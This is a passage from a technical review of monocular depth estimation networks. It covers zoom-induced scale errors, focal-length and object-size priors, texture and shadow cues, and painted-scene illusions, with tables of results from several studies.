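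To test the effect of removing the surroundings, the researchers pasted the crop onto a plain canvas at its original place and size. Depth Anything V2 Small's distances fell only to 0.96 of their earlier values. Enlarging the same content then reduced them to 0.58, so enlargement accounts for almost the whole effect in this model. UniDepthV2 showed the opposite pattern, with its distances changing by a factor of 0.75 when the surroundings were removed and 1.07 when the content was enlarged. Two models with nearly the same α can therefore fail for different reasons.

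### What happens when the models receive the true focal length

Depth Pro and DA3-Nested calculate depth by multiplying their focal length estimate by a second output that does not depend on it, so replacing the estimate with the true value only requires rescaling the depth. MoGe-2 and UniDepthV2 accept camera parameters as an optional input, so Noor and Arifin reran them with the true values. The last two columns give the typical scale error on ordinary, unzoomed photos as a difference in logarithms, where 0.1 means about 10%.

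| Model | α, own estimate | α, true value | Scale error, own estimate | Scale error, true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth Pro | 0.31 | −0.03 | 0.136 | 0.189 |
| DA3-Nested | 0.56 | −0.04 | 0.099 | 0.309 |
| MoGe-2 Small | 0.36 | −0.08 | 0.214 | 0.146 |
| UniDepthV2 Small | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.138 | 0.104 |

Supplying the true focal length removes most or all of the zoom error in all four models. In Depth Pro and DA3-Nested, all of this error therefore comes from their focal length estimates. But on ordinary photos, these two models were less accurate when given the true value, mainly on DIODE. Their second output seems to fit their own focal length estimates better than the real ones. An engineer who knows the camera's intrinsics cannot assume that entering them will make every model more accurate.

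The estimates grow too little because training penalizes large errors. When the evidence in a picture is weak, the estimate with the lowest expected error lies between the focal length that the evidence suggests and the average in the training data. In Noor and Arifin's simplified account, focal lengths in the training data have a variance of τ² on a logarithmic scale, and the evidence in a picture has noise of variance σ². The best estimate then changes by only a fraction β = τ² / (τ² + σ²) of any change in focal length on that scale. GeoCalib, a network built only to estimate camera parameters, has the same weakness, with a β of 0.60.

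### Fixes and their costs

If a model's focal length estimates shrink towards an average by a known fraction, a program can correct them. Noor and Arifin measured β by zooming unlabelled photos. They then averaged the model's focal length estimates on photos from the same source and divided each estimate's distance from that average by β, on a logarithmic scale. This reduced Depth Pro's α from 0.31 to 0.04 and barely changed its scale error on ordinary photos. When the average came from other datasets, α stayed low but the scale error on ordinary photos rose from 0.138 to 0.245. The correction also amplifies noise. DA3-Nested, whose focal length estimates are less reliable, passed the zoom test after the correction but became less accurate.

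When the zoom factor is known, as it often is on a phone, a program can multiply the depths by s^α. On three of the four datasets, this correction removed between 38% and 70% of the error that a 3× zoom adds to Depth Anything V2 Small, but on outdoor DIODE images it increased the mean error.

Noor and Arifin retrained Depth Anything V2 Small to return the same depths for a zoomed photo that the original network had given for the unzoomed one. On KITTI, this reduced α from 1.03 to 0.18, but the network also learned a new shortcut, treating blur as a sign of zoom. When they blurred an ordinary KITTI photo without zooming it, the predicted distances changed by 29.6%, compared with 1.1% before retraining. The shortcut would fail in ordinary use, because a real zoom lens produces a sharp picture, and fog or a dirty lens can blur an unzoomed one.

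They removed most of it by adding blurred, unzoomed photos whose depths had to stay the same. α then fell to 0.05 on KITTI and 0.07 on NYUv2, and the response to blur on KITTI fell to 4.9%. The costs were considerable:

- AbsRel on ordinary KITTI photos rose from 0.138 to 0.175.
- On outdoor DIODE images, which the retraining had not included, AbsRel rose from 0.731 to 1.000, and α was still 0.40.
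- With the real zoom lens, α fell only from 0.74 to 0.59.

Retraining only the part of Depth Pro that estimates focal length also failed to generalise. It reduced α on NYUv2 from 0.46 to 0.09 but raised it on outdoor DIODE images from −0.01 to 0.44. As with camera pose, the networks mostly learned the cameras and scenes in their new training data.

### Does the zoom test show that networks use size?

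Noor and Arifin conclude that Depth Anything V2 estimates distance mainly from how large things look. But the zoom test cannot separate the effect of size from that of vertical position, because a centred zoom stretches both in the same proportion. The result therefore need not contradict the 2019 finding of van Dijk and de Croon, whose networks did not respond to changes in size alone.

At 2×, the car's contact point moves from 59 to 119 pixels below the horizon. With the old focal length, the position formula gives 721 × 1.65 / 119, or 10 m, the same as the size formula. More generally, with an estimated focal length, the distance from the position formula changes by a factor of s^(β−1), so this formula also leads to α + β = 1. The two cues agree because squashing the scene doesn't change heights. The camera is still 1.65 m above a flat road, so both cues fit the wrong scene equally well.

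A network that ignored size completely could therefore have an α near 1. The control experiments do not rule this out, because enlarging the crop on a plain canvas also stretches both cues together. In Depth Pro and DA3-Nested, α + β is close to 1 whichever cue they use, because of how they multiply their two outputs.

On KITTI, Depth Anything V2 Small's α was 1.28, more than either formula predicts with a fixed focal length, so some other cue must contribute. Zooming into the four quarters of a picture instead of its centre gave roughly similar values of α. A network that had only memorised a distance for each image row should have responded very differently to upper and lower crops, because the same object lands on different rows. However, this result doesn't rule out a network using the gap between horizon and contact point, which doubles in any 2× crop.

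Separating the cues requires edits that change only one of them. The table gives the distance each formula would return with a fixed focal length.

| Change to the picture | Size formula | Position formula |
|---|---|---|
| Zoom the whole picture 2× about its centre | Half | Half |
| Enlarge one object 2×, keeping its contact point in place | Half | Unchanged |
| Lower one object to double its gap from the horizon, keeping its size | Unchanged | Half |
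| Render the scene with the camera twice as high | Unchanged | Half |

The tests in the second and third rows are versions of the 2019 pasted-car test, and running them on Depth Anything V2 would answer most of the question. The test in the fourth row avoids implausible pictures, such as those with toy-sized cars, because real cameras are mounted at many heights.

Arampatzakis and colleagues designed their cylinder images to isolate relative size, and three versions of MiDaS did well on them, with a δ1 of about 85%. However, the researchers fitted a scale and an offset before scoring. In an image with only two objects, like their published example, such a fit can make almost any two different depths match the true ones, so the score is weak evidence that MiDaS uses size correctly.

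### Familiar objects under zoom

Noor and Arifin also compared familiar objects, such as people, cars and chairs, with surfaces such as walls, floors and roads. They reasoned that if a network used the usual size of objects to set the scale, its depth estimates for those objects should change less with the zoom. On 429 images that contained both, the estimates for objects changed at least as much as those for surfaces. For Depth Anything V2 Small, the median α was 1.07 on objects and 1.01 on surfaces. The two medians were even closer for MoGe-2 (0.41 on objects, 0.39 on surfaces) and Depth Pro (0.38 on objects, 0.36 on surfaces).

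They found no sign that familiar objects anchor the scale, but their own derivation casts doubt on the expectation behind the comparison. A network that has learned the typical width of a car and applies a fixed focal length will still place an enlarged car nearer, although learning the car's length from front to back might help prevent this error. The result is therefore compatible with a network that relies heavily on object sizes or one that doesn't use them at all. It does show that a zoom changes the predicted distances of objects and surfaces by nearly the same factor, so the error is close to a pure scale error.

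### How often current models get the scale wrong

Jiang and colleagues measured how often scale errors occur in ordinary photos, rather than in the special case of zoomed ones. They tested 11 architectures on 4,406 indoor and outdoor images from seven datasets. They ran seven architectures both with and without the true camera intrinsics and the other four only with them, for a total of 18 evaluations.

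An image counted as a failure if fewer than half of its pixels had an estimate within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth. Averaged over the datasets, the failure rate ranged from 7.7% for MoGe-3 with true intrinsics to 44.0% for Depth Pro without them. Average scores do not show these failures. MoGe-3 has almost the same mean δ1 on KITTI and on ETH3D, a dataset of varied indoor and outdoor scenes, but it fails on 0.3% of KITTI images and 5.5% of ETH3D images.

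To separate scale from shape, the researchers multiplied each failed depth map by the single factor that best matched it to the true depths. They counted a shape as right if at least 90% of pixels then fell within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth. By that standard, 78.8% of the 15,085 failures had the right shape and only the wrong scale. By the looser failure criterion, 98.3% no longer counted as failures after the correction.

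The criterion is somewhat biased towards this conclusion. A scale error just over 25% makes every pixel wrong even when the depth map's shape is perfect, whereas a shape error counts only if it makes half the pixels wrong. In a second calculation, which used no threshold, overall scale still accounted for 93% of the logarithmic error on failed images. DepthVLM, which is built on a vision-language model, was an exception, with only 17% of its failures due to scale alone.

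A constant scale error would be easy to correct, since one measured distance would calibrate the robot permanently. Metric3D v2 has a nearly constant error on DIODE, where it overestimates the scale of nearly every image by a factor of about 1.5. MoGe-2 with true intrinsics has almost no average bias on DIODE, but it fails on 19.1% of the images because it overestimates some and underestimates others, which no single correction can fix.

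Supplying the true focal length cut MoGe-2's failure rate from 20.5% to 8.1% and Depth Pro's from 44.0% to 31.4%. The remaining failures occur because, even when the focal length is known, a single picture contains neither an object's real height nor the camera's height.

### The same table with and without objects

HAMMER, one of the seven datasets, comes close to a controlled experiment on what the picture has to contain. In each of six scenes, a robot arm carried the camera along the same path twice, once past a table with objects on it and once past the empty table. Jiang and colleagues matched 371 pairs of images with the same viewpoint and background.

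Adding objects reduced the average scale error for 10 of the 11 architectures, and the mean failure rate fell from 49% to 30%. The improvement was almost the same when the researchers calculated the scale from the shared background alone, so the objects changed the estimated distance of the whole scene. The evidence is limited because there were only six scenes, but a test that treated each scene as one observation gave a one-sided p-value of 0.03.

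Adding objects reduced the estimated distances for all 11 architectures, by 11% to 19% on average. Most had placed the empty table too far away, so their estimates moved towards the correct distance, as they would if the networks recognised a mug or a bottle and used its usual size. The exception, MetricAnything-DepthMap, had already placed the empty table about 7% too near, and with objects it placed the table 18% too near. If it had used the objects' true sizes, its estimate should have moved farther away. This suggests that the networks use a cruder rule, such as "cluttered pictures are usually close-ups", which would reduce the estimates in every case.

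Another comparison in the study fits the cruder rule. In four recordings of flat or folded boards with printed patterns, the architectures almost always underestimated distance, typically by factors of 1.8 to 2.3. Recordings of plain boards showed no such consistent error. A printed pattern can be any size, so it provides little information about scale, but it fills the picture with detail. The camera's path also differed between these recordings, so the pattern may not be the cause.

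The table experiment shows that the content of a picture affects the estimated scale even when the camera, viewpoint and background stay the same. The objects' usual sizes may not explain this effect, because the objects also added texture, edges and shapes. Repeating the recordings with half-size replicas would help distinguish these explanations. A network that relied on usual sizes would place the replicas up to twice as far away as the full-size objects, while one that responded only to texture, edges and shapes would place them at about the same distance.

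Other evidence suggests that networks make poor use of familiar sizes even when they are plainly available. Xiangli, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Honey, I Shrunk the Arc de Triomphe!*, describe a tourist photo in which MoGe-2 gave the people in front of the monument a plausible height but made the monument 18.8 m wide instead of 44.8 m. No single scale factor can correct this reconstruction, because enlarging the monument to its true width would also make the people far too tall.

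They blame the training data. Real outdoor scenes with distances in metres come mostly from cars with LiDAR, and indoor scanners have a short range, so large buildings seen from afar are rare. After further training on landmark photos and stereo video with known scale, the model's width estimate improved to 43.4 m. However, the retrained model scored lower on the seven everyday datasets, with a mean δ1 of 0.734 without intrinsics, compared with 0.768 for MoGe-2, according to results that Jiang and colleagues cite.

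### Supplying object sizes explicitly

If networks do not reliably use object sizes, another program can supply them. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *UniMetric*, apply this idea to models that reconstruct a scene from video but leave its scale unknown. The method has four steps:

1. A vision-language model picks out familiar objects in each frame and gives a range for the real height of each, such as 1.5 to 1.7 m for a small car.
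2. A segmentation model marks the pixels of each object and of the surface it stands on.
3. The program measures each object's height in the reconstruction, in the reconstruction's own unknown units, at right angles to that surface.
4. Dividing the real height range by the reconstructed height gives a range of possible scale factors. The program looks for one factor that fits all the ranges and multiplies the whole scene by it.

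Several objects whose sizes are only roughly known can together give a reconstruction a fairly precise scale. Suppose a reconstruction contains a car 0.5 units tall, a door 0.65 units tall and a pedestrian 0.55 units tall. If the car is really between 1.4 and 1.8 m tall, one unit is between 2.8 and 3.6 m. A door height of 1.95 to 2.1 m narrows this to between 3.0 and 3.23 m, and a pedestrian height of 1.5 to 1.9 m is consistent with that whole range.

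Yang and colleagues first tested the idea with perfect relative heights, so that only the size guesses could be wrong. The average scale error was 4.5% to 7.2% with a single observation, depending on the dataset, and fell to 1.1% to 2.2% with up to 50 observations.

On real reconstructions from nine models, UniMetric reduced the mean AbsRel by 54.2%. This figure overstates the method's benefit, because most of the uncorrected reconstructions were not in metres. A fairer comparison applies different sources of scale to the same reconstruction. On the driving dataset nuScenes, UniMetric's AbsRel was 0.152, compared with 0.212 for the best of four metric depth networks. The best possible single scale factor would have given 0.087. UniMetric also led on a dataset recorded with handheld, legged and wheeled platforms, but there the prompt included a table of typical object sizes.

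### When size priors mislead

Averaging helps only if the errors in the size guesses are independent. When UniMetric used a single poor reference, the observation it had given the lowest weight, its δ1 accuracy on nuScenes fell from 82.0% to 45.4%.

The error in a size-based distance is easy to calculate, because the estimate equals the true distance multiplied by the assumed height and divided by the real height:

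| Object | Real height | Assumed height | 20 m is estimated as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child taken for an adult | 1.1 m | 1.7 m | 31 m |
| Child's pedal car taken for a car | 0.6 m | 1.5 m | 50 m |
| Very low sports car | 1.15 m | 1.5 m | 26 m |
| Raised off-road truck taken for a car | 3.0 m | 1.5 m | 10 m |

Objects that are unusually small for their category produce the dangerous overestimates. A good vision-language model should recognise a child or a sports car and adjust the range. Toys and scale models are harder to recognise because their makers try to make them look like the real thing. Xiangli and colleagues concede that a photo alone is not enough to completely rule out a carefully built toy Arc de Triomphe. UniMetric's general prompt asks for upright objects with visible tops and bottoms and excludes shadows and reflections, but does not mention toys, statues or pictures of objects.

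A single toy among ordinary objects can badly distort the estimated scale, because UniMetric penalises the square of the distance between the chosen factor and each object's range. Suppose nine objects all allow a factor of 3.0 to 3.3, and the program treats a one-fifth-scale model car as a real one, which gives a range of 15 to 16.5. With equal weights, the best compromise is 4.47, which makes every distance in the scene at least 35% too large. An engineer could at least see that the ranges conflict. In a model village, all the objects are too small by the same factor, so the ranges agree and the program chooses the wrong scale without any visible conflict.

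Size priors also don't solve the zoom problem in a single picture. When a zoomed scene is reconstructed as squashed in depth, every object still has a normal height, so checking heights doesn't reveal that all the distances are too short. Video can help, because the way a scene shifts as the camera moves also depends on the focal length.

Physical measurements of scale avoid assumptions about objects. Jiang and colleagues note that one known length in the scene could largely correct most of the failures they found. Lens blur is another possible source of scale. *DfD-GS* (Ueda, Yagawa and colleagues, 2026) combines a sharp photo with a deliberately defocused one from the same position. The blur radius is proportional to the difference between 1/Z and 1/Z₀, where Z is the object's distance and Z₀ is the focus distance, and the camera's settings determine the constant. With the lens focused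 at 1 m, a real car 20 m away would be almost twice as blurred as a model car 2 m away, even if their outlines matched exactly.

In their tests, changes in the field of view affected the scale less than they did for networks using one photo. However, most of the evidence comes from computer-generated blur, and blur is hard to measure on plain or overexposed surfaces. The cue also weakens with distance. In this example, the blur changes by only about 1% between 20 m and 25 m, so the cue suits a robot arm or an indoor robot better than a car.

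## Texture, outlines and shadows

A network can use an object's position or size only if it separates the object from whatever lies behind it. That step depends on how surfaces and outlines look. Researchers often use the word "texture" for all of this, but it covers three different things:

- Surface pattern is the fine detail of a material, such as brick, fur or gravel. It helps to identify an object but gives no distance.
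- Contrast at outlines is a change in brightness where one thing ends and another begins, such as a dark tyre against pale asphalt. It shows where an object is in the image.
- A texture gradient is the way an even pattern looks finer as a surface recedes. It is a true depth cue, and Danier and colleagues test it separately from light and shadow in their benchmark.

On flat ground, a pattern that repeats every p metres has a spacing of fp/Z pixels horizontally and fYp/Z² pixels vertically. Doubling the distance halves the horizontal spacing and quarters the vertical spacing. Comparing the spacings at two places therefore gives the ratio of their distances, even if p is unknown.

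In images from the driving camera in the earlier examples, 2 cm gravel stones 10 m away are 1.4 pixels apart horizontally and 0.24 vertically, which is too fine to see. For a floor robot whose camera has the same focal length and sits 30 cm up, a 2 cm carpet pattern 1 m away has a spacing of 14 pixels horizontally and 4 vertically. Experiments on KITTI are therefore mostly about surface pattern and outlines, while an indoor robot could also use the texture gradient.

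### What flat colours remove

Van Dijk and de Croon altered whole KITTI images and measured how MonoDepth's error changed. In two of the alterations, they changed only colour, either by turning the images grey or by replacing hue and saturation with false values while keeping the brightness of every pixel. In two more, they painted each object a flat colour, either the average colour of its class or the arbitrary bright colour that KITTI's labels assign to that class.

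| Test images | AbsRel | δ1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.124 | 84.1% |
| Greyscale | 0.130 | 83.1% |
| False colours, original brightness | 0.128 | 81.6% |
| Flat label colours | 0.192 | 71.4% |
| Flat class-average colours | 0.244 | 69.1% |

Colour has little effect on MonoDepth's accuracy, but filling each object class with its average colour almost doubles the error. This does not prove that the network relies on surface pattern, because the flat colouring also removes shading, wheels, windows and the boundary between two overlapping cars of the same class. Class labels normally count lane markings and the shadow under a car as road, so those disappear too, along with much of the linear perspective.

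MonoDepth did better on the flat version with label colours than on the one with average colours, which suggests that outlines matter more than realistic surfaces. Average colours are realistic but give a greyish car on a greyish road a weak outline, while the unrealistic label colours separate neighbouring regions clearly. Van Dijk and de Croon also suspect that the network depends on contrast between adjacent regions, or on light and dark areas within objects.

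### Obstacles that vanish without a shadow

Van Dijk and de Croon pasted a fridge, a dog and a car into road scenes. MonoDepth detected the car, but its depth map showed flat road where the fridge and the dog were.

Missing an object is worse for a robot than misjudging its distance. Suppose the network misses a box 1 m tall and 1 m wide that stands 20 m ahead. The depth map then shows the road that the box hides. By the position formula, this stretch runs from 20 m to 51 m, and a planner would treat all of it as free. The box covers about 36 by 36 pixels, or 0.3% of a KITTI image, so missing it would barely change the network's AbsRel.

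Unfamiliarity alone does not explain the failure, because MonoDepth detected other pasted shapes that resembled nothing in its training data. To find out what it needed, the researchers removed parts of a car until it disappeared from the depth map:

- Without its interior, the car still appeared almost unchanged, as if the network had filled in the outline.
- Without its side edges or bottom edge, the network no longer detected it as a car-shaped obstacle. When only the bottom edge was missing, the two sides appeared as separate thin objects.

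A further test varied the brightness and thickness of the object's bottom edge across 60 background scenes. A completely black edge at least 13 pixels thick brought the average distance error below 10%, measured against MonoDepth's own estimate for a filled shape with realistic texture. At 20 m, 13 pixels correspond to a band 36 cm high. A white edge did not have this effect, even though its contrast with the road was similar. A black edge also gave a smaller error than a realistically textured one. The network therefore seems to respond to darkness at the bottom of an object more than to contrast in general.

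In a final test, MonoDepth detected both the fridge and the dog when a black shadow was added under each. It detected the fridge only up to the gap between its two doors, probably because it treated that horizontal line as the fridge's upper edge.

The training data explains well why MonoDepth uses the dark band under an object as a shortcut. Van Dijk and de Croon found a shadow under almost every car in KITTI, which Geiger and colleagues recorded entirely in daylight. A pale object that sits flush with the road may lack this band, as may a car at night with headlights shining underneath it. The tests covered only MonoDepth, so they do not show how common the shortcut was among networks of that time.

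Mortimer and Wünsche repeated the shadow test with DPT, which detected objects such as the fridge with or without a shadow, showing that a depth network can work without this cue. DPT's transformer architecture and its broader training data could equally explain the result. The version they used is also partly convolutional, because it passes the image through a ResNet-50 before the transformer stages.

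### The texture-shape conflict test

The idea that convolutional networks depend on texture comes from image classification. Geirhos and Michaelis (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested it with pictures whose texture and shape came from different objects. A style-transfer program combined the outline of a cat from one photo with the skin of an elephant from another. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, classified the result as an Indian elephant with 63.9% confidence. People mostly classify such pictures by shape.

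The usual score, shape bias, is the share of answers that match the shape, out of those that match either the shape or the texture. According to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), a standard ResNet-50's answers match the texture in 70–80% of trials.

Training can reverse this preference for texture over shape without changing the architecture. Geirhos and Michaelis made a ResNet-50 rely on shape by training it on stylised copies of ImageNet. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025), a training schedule modelled on the development of human sight raised a ResNet-50's shape bias from 0.34 to 0.90.

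The test itself has also drawn criticism. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, identify three flaws:

- The "texture" in the pictures includes colour and pieces of outline from the second object.
- It covers the background as well as the object, which gives the texture answer more of the picture.
- The human participants chose their answers by clicking on silhouettes, which may have steered them towards shape.

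Even people have trouble naming the texture in these pictures. In a user study for *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026), agreement was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. *Visual Anagrams* reports that removing texture only from the background raises a network's shape bias, even though the shapes stay the same.

Burgert and colleagues measured reliance differently, by suppressing one kind of information at a time and recording how much accuracy remained. They reduced texture with a smoothing filter that preserves strong edges. They disrupted overall shape by cutting the image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces, and used a 6 × 6 grid to disrupt local shape as well.

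| What the image lost | Accuracy retained by a standard ResNet-50 |
|---|---|
| Texture | 80% |
| Overall shape | 83% |
| Local shape | 28% |

By this measure, the network depends mostly on local pieces of outline. When local shape was suppressed, people retained 76% of their accuracy, and a ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe retained 62%. Shuffling creates artificial seams as well as breaking up shapes, so the seams may cause part of the drop in accuracy. But the change from 28% to 62% within one architecture is hard to reconcile with the view that convolution itself determines which cues a network uses.

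### Watercolours, sketches and borrowed textures

Bae, Moon and Im (2023), in *Deep Digging into the Generalization of Self-Supervised Monocular Depth Estimation*, applied the idea to depth networks. They trained a transformer and a hybrid model on KITTI video, then tested both, along with convolutional networks also trained on KITTI, on three altered versions of the 697 test images. The watercolour version smooths away fine detail but keeps colour. The pencil-sketch version removes colour and most surface detail. The third uses style transfer to cover the scene with the texture of another picture.

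The table gives AbsRel for each version. The hybrid, MonoFormer, is their own design and combines a ResNet-50 with four transformer layers.

| Network | Type | Parameters | Normal | Watercolour | Pencil sketch | Style transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monodepth2 | Convolutional | 15 million | 0.115 | 0.170 | 0.196 | 0.435 |
| PackNet-SfM | Convolutional | 128 million | 0.111 | 0.174 | 0.204 | 0.379 |
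| R-MSFM6 | Convolutional | 4 million | 0.112 | 0.194 | 0.217 | 0.394 |
| ViT version | Transformer | 138 million | 0.118 | 0.152 | 0.174 | 0.378 |
| MonoFormer | Hybrid | 159 million | 0.104 | 0.140 | 0.151 | 0.351 |

Bae and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks have a strong texture bias and transformers a strong shape bias. The watercolour and sketch results fit that conclusion, but under style transfer, which disturbs texture most, the transformer and PackNet are nearly equal, at 0.378 and 0.379. The networks also differ in size and in much of their design. Size alone cannot explain the transformer's lead on watercolours and sketches, because PackNet is nearly as large and did no better there than the much smaller Monodepth2.

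They also scored how much shape information each network's internal activity contains by summing correlation coefficients over 697 image pairs. The transformer scored 697, the highest possible value, which would require a perfect correlation for every pair. That is implausible, so this score deserves little weight.

This test is harder to interpret for depth networks than for classifiers. A classifier shown a cat with elephant skin can answer "cat" or "elephant", and its answer shows whether it relied more on shape or texture. A street with borrowed textures still has only one correct depth map, so a higher error shows that the alteration disturbed the network, but not that the network had used texture to estimate distance. Style transfer also blurs and distorts outlines, which would raise the error even of a network that relied entirely on outlines.

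### Swapping the encoder

A follow-up by Bae, Hwang and Im (2023), *A Study on the Generality of Neural Network Structures*, comes closer to isolating the effect of architecture. They replaced only MonoFormer's encoder, the part that extracts features from the image. Every encoder was pretrained on ImageNet and then trained the same way on KITTI. The table again gives AbsRel.

| Encoder | Type | Normal | Watercolour | Pencil sketch | Style transfer |
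|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | Convolutional | 0.111 | 0.159 | 0.176 | 0.219 |
| SLaK | Convolutional | 0.117 | 0.170 | 0.268 | 0.224 |
| ViT | Transformer | 0.118 | 0.152 | 0.174 | 0.186 |
| Twins | Transformer | 0.125 | 0.166 | 0.205 | 0.232 |
| RegionViT | Transformer | 0.113 | 0.179 | 0.260 | 0.242 |
| MonoFormer's own | Hybrid | 0.104 | 0.140 | 0.151 | 0.175 |

The results for convolutional and transformer encoders overlap. ConvNeXt, which is purely convolutional, outperformed two of the three transformers on every altered version and nearly matched ViT on watercolours and sketches. It also had a lower error than ViT on night, fog and rain scenes. RegionViT, a transformer, did about as badly as the weaker convolutional encoder.

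Bae and colleagues found the same pattern when they measured how similar each encoder's output was for an original image and its altered copy. The output of ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, stayed about as stable as that of the transformers, while the output of RegionViT, a transformer, changed as much as that of typical convolutional networks. They conclude that texture bias is not intrinsic to convolutional networks, nor shape bias to transformers. In their view, combining information from the whole image favours shape, and working on small neighbourhoods favours texture.

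SLaK fits that explanation poorly. It uses filters as large as 51 × 51 to take in more of the image at once, yet its error on pencil sketches was the highest of the six.

Pretraining may explain some of these differences. All the encoders started from ImageNet weights, but different teams had produced those weights with different training recipes. Burgert and colleagues' tests of two ResNet-50s show how much the recipe can matter. To isolate the effect of architecture, researchers would have to train every encoder from scratch on the same images with the same recipe.

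The style-transfer scores are not comparable between the two studies. Monodepth2 scored 0.435 in the first and 0.247 in the second, although its watercolour and sketch scores are identical in both, so the style images or settings must have changed. The second study also ranks GLPDepth, a transformer trained on measured distances, as the most robust network overall. However, five of GLPDepth's six sketch scores exactly match its style-transfer scores, which looks like a copying error.

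### What outlines alone can provide indoors

In *Depth Insight*, Wu, Heng and colleagues (2023) trained several copies of the same network, a U-Net built on ResNet-50, on the indoor dataset NYU. They gave each copy only one kind of information during training, instead of altering the input of a finished network.

| Training and test input | δ1 | AbsRel |
|---|---|---|
| Full colour photo | 98.1% | 0.041 |
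| Edge map only | 96.5% | 0.056 |
| Shuffled patches of 16 × 16 pixels | 50.0% | 0.319 |
| Colour photo with scrambled structure | 43.5% | 0.475 |
| Saturation with scrambled structure | 36.9% | 0.532 |
| Greyscale photo with scrambled structure | 36.1% | 0.563 |

Depth estimates from line drawings (edge maps) were almost as accurate as those from photos. Wu and colleagues conclude that shape contributes far more than texture or colour, but edge maps and shuffled patches differ in more than shape, texture and colour. An edge map preserves each object's position, apparent size and overlap with other objects, and the converging lines of walls and floors. It can also include edges from surface patterns, as they acknowledge. Shuffling moves the patches, and the matching pieces of the depth map, to random places, so it destroys vertical position and perspective as well as outlines. Larger patches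 retain much of this information, and δ1 rose to 74.2% with 64-pixel patches and 93.1% with 128-pixel patches.

The scores look too good. A plain U-Net reached a δ1 of 98.1%, while the best specialised network in a later comparison on NYU reached 93.7% (Yao, Wu and Zhang, 2024, *Improving Depth Gradient Continuity in Transformers*). Wu and colleagues set aside 10% of the data for testing. If they chose those images at random, the network may have seen nearly identical views of the same rooms during training, and an edge map could be enough for it to recognise a room.

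The experiment shows that outlines can contain enough information to estimate depth indoors. A network trained on ordinary photos may not use outlines in the same way, because it can learn to use any other cue in the picture.

Yao and colleagues looked at that kind of network more directly. They trained a ResNet-50 and a SegFormer transformer on NYU photos with the same data processing, loss function and number of iterations. For each, they trained a second network to black out as much of the photo as possible while keeping the estimated depth map nearly unchanged. The pixels left visible are the ones the depth network relies on most.

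The pixels useful to the transformer for estimating depth lay mainly along object boundaries and in the outer parts of the image. Its depth maps had a clearer overall structure than the convolutional network's but contained unnatural jumps in depth on smooth surfaces. A mask shows where the useful pixels are but not which cue they supply, because a table's boundary, for example, gives information about its size, position and perspective.

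*Self-Supervised Perceptually Interpretable Monocular Depth Estimation* (2026) proposes a network that has a separate branch for each visual cue and combines their depth estimates at the end. Researchers can therefore remove one branch and measure how performance on KITTI changes. The results show how much this network relies on each cue, but an ordinary network may rely on them differently.

### New materials on the same objects

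Most current depth models contain both convolutional networks and transformers, so the contrast between the two is of little use for understanding them. Liu and colleagues describe the common design as a transformer encoder that extracts features, followed by a convolutional decoder that turns them into a depth map. Whether these models still rely on surface appearance depends as much on their training as on their architecture.

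Nugent, Wu and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence in *Evaluating Robustness of Monocular Depth Estimation with Procedural Scene Perturbations*. They rendered 38 scenes, each built around a chair, desk, cabinet, fish or cactus, and changed one property at a time. In one test, they gave the main object a new material, such as floor tiles on a chair, and in another they replaced every material in the scene. Neither test changed the geometry, so a correct depth map should stay the same.

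For five of the nine models, the depth maps before and after a change could be compared without using the true depth. The average inconsistency was 1.44 for new lighting, 1.88 for a new material on the object, 2.04 for new materials everywhere and 2.42 for camera roll. Material changes disturbed the models less than camera roll did but more than lighting changes, even though the lighting changes included strong shadows.

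Models with transformer encoders differed considerably from one another. The table shows how much each model's error varied when materials changed. Lower values mean more stable accuracy.

| Model | New material on the object | New materials everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| MiDaS | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Depth Anything | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Depth Anything V2 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Metric3D v2 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Depth Pro | 0.25 | 0.42 |

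The two versions of Depth Anything have largely the same architecture and differ mainly in their training data, so the data is the most likely reason for the improvement. Nugent and colleagues suggest that the newer version benefits from training on a large set of real photos labelled by another model.

Depth Anything V2 builds on DINOv2, a general vision transformer that learned from images without any depth labels. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) examined which visual features inside DINOv2 help to predict depth. Its authors edited images to suppress shadows, smooth surfaces or emphasise perspective lines and recorded which features responded. The features fell into three main groups:

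- converging lines and other signs of perspective
- cast shadows and gradual changes in lighting
- abrupt changes between finely detailed and plain regions

Some features responded to more than one kind of edit. A depth model that starts from DINOv2 therefore begins with shadow and texture information as well as geometry, and later training determines how much it uses each.

The material test measures only the estimated shape of the main object, a limitation that matters for robots. Before scoring, Nugent and colleagues fitted a scale, and for many comparisons an offset, to that object's depth alone. If a new material made a chair appear twice as far away without changing its shape, the score would stay the same.

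Other evidence on scale is mixed. Noor and Arifin's blur test suggests that the finest surface detail has little influence on estimated distance, while the printed boards in Jiang and colleagues' study suggest that bolder patterns may make a surface seem nearer. A fair test would involve printing several patterns on the same board and filming each from the same positions.

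## Painted scenes, pictures and glass

A printed picture can mislead a depth network more than a plain pattern can, because the picture contains depth cues for a scene that isn't there.

### Why one image may not settle the question

Suppose a wall stands across the road, 20 m ahead of the driving camera from the earlier examples, and a painter has continued the road on it. A point on the real road 40 m away would appear 30 pixels below the horizon. The painter can reproduce it with a spot 82.5 cm up the wall, which also appears 30 pixels below the horizon. If the painter places every spot this way, the wall and the open road produce the same image from that one camera position. Vertical position, apparent size and perspective then all indicate open road where the wall stands.

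Real pictures are imperfect illusions of depth. A painted wall has edges, its lighting may not match the sky, and the paint has a grain. These cues are faint, and a network will use them only if it has learned in training that a visible border or a wrong shadow outweighs everything else in the picture.

A second viewpoint gives much stronger evidence. After the car has driven 10 m, the painted spot appears 59 pixels below the horizon, whereas the real road point it depicts would appear 40 pixels below. A second camera 54 cm to the side would show every spot on the wall shifted by 19 pixels. On a real road, the shift would shrink with distance, to 10 pixels at 40 m.

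A robot that mistakes a picture for a real scene may stop unnecessarily at a chalk drawing of a pit on flat pavement, or drive into a wall that has a picture of open road on it.

### Street art with and without its surroundings

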